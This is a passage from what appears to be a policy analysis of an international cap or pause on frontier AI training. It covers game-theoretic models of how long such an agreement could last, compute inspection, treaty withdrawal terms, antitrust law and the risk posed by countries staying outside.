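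m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That maximum is enough to deter a breach only while the window is at least 6.89 months long, which it is until month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
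|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would leave them worse off than racing, which pays 1.0.

The terms of the agreement and the similarity of the two countries can move the final date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
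|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive. With cheaper monitoring, the example reaches its limit at 31.8 months, because beyond that the pause would end before a secret programme could catch up.

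These dates rest on estimated and illustrative inputs, so they are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project estimated the six-month lead and the 12 months to catch up, and Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. In the example, control over advanced AI is worth four times as much as everything else a country gains from survival. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. The example also assumes that findings are always true and public, and that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive gain. The leader's opportunity to cheat is fixed at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end in month 12.4.

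The results depend most on the catastrophe risks. Elsewhere in the same paper, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With the lower risks of the 25 percent case, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement can hold for only about three days at the original monitoring cost.

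In the main example, a country that attempted a breach would have a 68 percent chance of success, even where monitoring deters it from trying. Lowering that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, far more than either country would pay for. The countries might also race despite the monitoring if each expected the other to race. The window shrinks as long as compute grows, and of all the results this one depends least on the chosen numbers. The five-year pause in Plan A would therefore probably need much cheaper monitoring, slower chip production or both.

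### What lasting commons have in common

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom listed eight features that lasting arrangements for sharing pastures, forests, water and fishing grounds tended to have. These included clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who were users or answered to users, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated or serious offences.

In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishermen agreed on a list of eligible boats and a set of named fishing spots. Each September they drew lots for the spots, and every day each boat moved to the next one, so they all got a turn at the best ones. Monitoring took almost no effort, because a fisherman who found someone else in his spot had good reason to object.

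It is fairly clear today which companies a frontier AI agreement would need to include, because few have enough chips to compete. This would become less clear as better methods let smaller companies build dangerous systems. Monitoring is already harder than in the Alanya fishery, since a developer can't see a rival's training run while doing its own work and has to rely on inspectors. In Gan's model, the cost of inspection largely determines how long an agreement lasts.

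The only punishment in that model is a return to racing, which also hurts the country that imposes it. Countries could also agree on graduated penalties, such as extra inspections for a late report or a miscounted training run, and the loss of some permitted compute for a repeated offence. These would keep a small breach from ending the agreement. They would do little against a secret programme that could win a decisive lead, because there might be no second offence to punish.

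In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements and found good support for Ostrom's list. Most of the evidence comes from local communities whose members expect to live together for decades. The list is a useful guide to what an AI agreement should contain, but it is little help in predicting whether two rival powers would keep to one.

### What inspectors could count

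Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden data centres. Inspectors can do the most at a known data centre, where they can count the chips, measure electricity and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared job to see whether the results match. If they still have doubts, they can have the power cut.

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement.

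That search is the weakest part. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it had identified housed only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI worked mainly from public sources, while governments could demand sales records and question employees. The AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips is therefore possible, though nobody has tested it.

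Even the missing 1.5 percent would matter, because it would equal about 240,000 H100s, which could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of their peak speed. Satellites would probably detect that many chips in one place. They might not if the owner spread the chips over dozens of ordinary buildings, although training one model across so many sites would be slower and harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as dangerous training runs need less compute.

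Under a cap on large training runs, inspectors check what they can measure best. A ban on new methods relies much more on employees who are willing to report their colleagues, because inspectors can't count ideas and may misjudge what a permitted computing job is for.

### How a country could leave

A country that can't legally leave an agreement may refuse to join or may break it secretly. Most arms treaties therefore let a member withdraw after giving notice, and often require it to explain which extraordinary events have endangered its highest interests. The member itself judges whether such events have happened. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles.

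| Agreement | Duration | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months |
| START nuclear arms treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 5 years, with one 2-year extension | 4 months |

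Finke's four-month withdrawal period is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to match the members. That country would still have to build a data centre, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would include no right to withdraw.

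A short notice period protects members better against outsiders than against one another. A member could secretly prepare a large training run, give notice and start the run four months later, before its rivals were ready. Inspections would have to continue throughout the notice period, and members would need to keep their own ability to restart. Even so, an open withdrawal is much less dangerous than a secret breach, because everyone knows when the race may resume.

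A fixed end date has a similar weakness, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse after five years will spend the last year preparing to race. Finke would use the five years to set up an organisation that proposes conditions for raising the limit. The members would then have to accept those conditions, extend the agreement or let it end. None of the eight international agreements in Finke's survey defines in advance when it has achieved its purpose, so the organisation would have little precedent to follow.

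### Where governments and companies stand

The US government has given little sign that it would accept a cap, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown. The United States and China did agree in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, where they could discuss a limit, but the agreement doesn't commit either country to one.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American chip controls make a shared safety regime impossible. Researchers first discussed limits on compute as a way to prevent misuse by anyone, but American policy turned them into a means of slowing China. Beijing therefore has reason to suspect that any limit on compute serves the same purpose. The essay also warns that a government that expects the first AGI to give its rival a decisive advantage might attack data centres or act against Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

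The two governments agreed to the September dialogue while the controls were in force, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But talking requires much less trust than letting a rival inspect data centres. Washington could give Beijing a reason to join by offering to relax some controls in return for inspections. Doing so would reduce the lead that makes a pause less risky for the United States, though, so the inspections would have to be working before the controls were relaxed.

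Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei of Anthropic and Altman of OpenAI have all spoken in favour of some kind of collective slowdown. Meta has signed the White House Accord, which leaves it free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, such statements should make each company somewhat more confident that the others would stop. But a reckless company could make the same statements, since they require no sacrifice. Anthropic's postponed training run and OpenAI's pauses are better evidence because they used up valuable time, though both companies chose the terms themselves. Agreeing in advance to let an outsider order a stop would be even more convincing.

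### Would a cap become a cartel?

Leading companies could use a cap to keep out competitors, especially if a regulator allocated compute according to past use, as many governments did with fishing quotas. Customers might then pay more for worse products.

The leaders' support for a limit doesn't prove that they want to shut out smaller competitors, because in the racing models every developer gains from a common rule when the shared danger is large enough. Their position on the cap's design is better evidence. A high threshold would exempt small companies, and a regulator could auction permits, reserve some for newcomers and limit how many one company may hold. If the leaders opposed all of these measures, critics would have good reason to doubt their motives.

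Competition law is a more immediate obstacle to a private agreement. American courts generally treat a pact between competitors to limit output as illegal, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Agreements to limit innovation can also break the law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

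A government-imposed cap avoids most of this problem, since companies can lobby for a law and must obey it once it passes. Governments can also permit some cooperation without a new law. The US Defense Production Act lets companies make certain voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. It is unclear whether a limit on AI development would qualify, so a specific law would be safer. It would also bind developers that refuse to sign an agreement.

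### Who would control the limit?

An institution that decides who may train frontier AI would hold enormous power. A government could threaten to withhold permits from a company that criticises it, and an international body could favour its strongest members. Finke similarly argues that a single global AI project could become more powerful than many of the countries that set it up.

Simple limits reduce this danger. The AI Futures Project prefers compute rules to risk assessments in this respect because a rule that requires every company to reserve the same share of its compute can't be used to single out one of them. An official might still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but a wrong figure for compute is easier to expose than a biased judgment about risk. Published limits, a right of appeal and inspectors from several countries would help too.

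Dividing a total into tradable shares requires officials to make more decisions than setting a uniform ceiling does, and so creates more opportunities for favouritism. But an unrestricted race can also concentrate power. If the first company or government to build superintelligence could keep it for itself, that developer would have more power than any regulator of training runs.

### What if someone stays outside?

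A cap that leaves out a capable rival may let that rival take the lead. Gan calculates what happens when the leading country slows down by various methods while the follower keeps racing. The results depend heavily on whether the first country to build the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other's programme.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both programmes run to completion |
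|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Bars its newest models from research | 87% | 97% |
| Limits its assessed risk each month | 97% | 99% |

The last two methods reduce the danger from the leader's programme. But they delay it mainly near the end, when its AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to catch up, and there are then two highly dangerous programmes. Slowing down too much causes a similar problem. The common rule that suits a group of domestic companies, which allows 0.06 percent of compute for capability research, would let the follower overtake the leader after about 14 months.

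A moderate domestic limit can therefore make sense even if China doesn't join, but only for a while. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy, and that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Better security would gain more time. In Gan's calculation, if the follower copies the leader at half the rate, it takes almost 15 months to catch up instead of 12. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent, again assuming that whoever finishes first ends the danger.

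A smaller country outside the agreement would be easier to hold back than China, because it would have to buy its chips from a handful of suppliers. If the countries where those suppliers are based were members, they could block sales to it. Blocking sales would work less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, so China's participation matters far more than the number of countries that sign.
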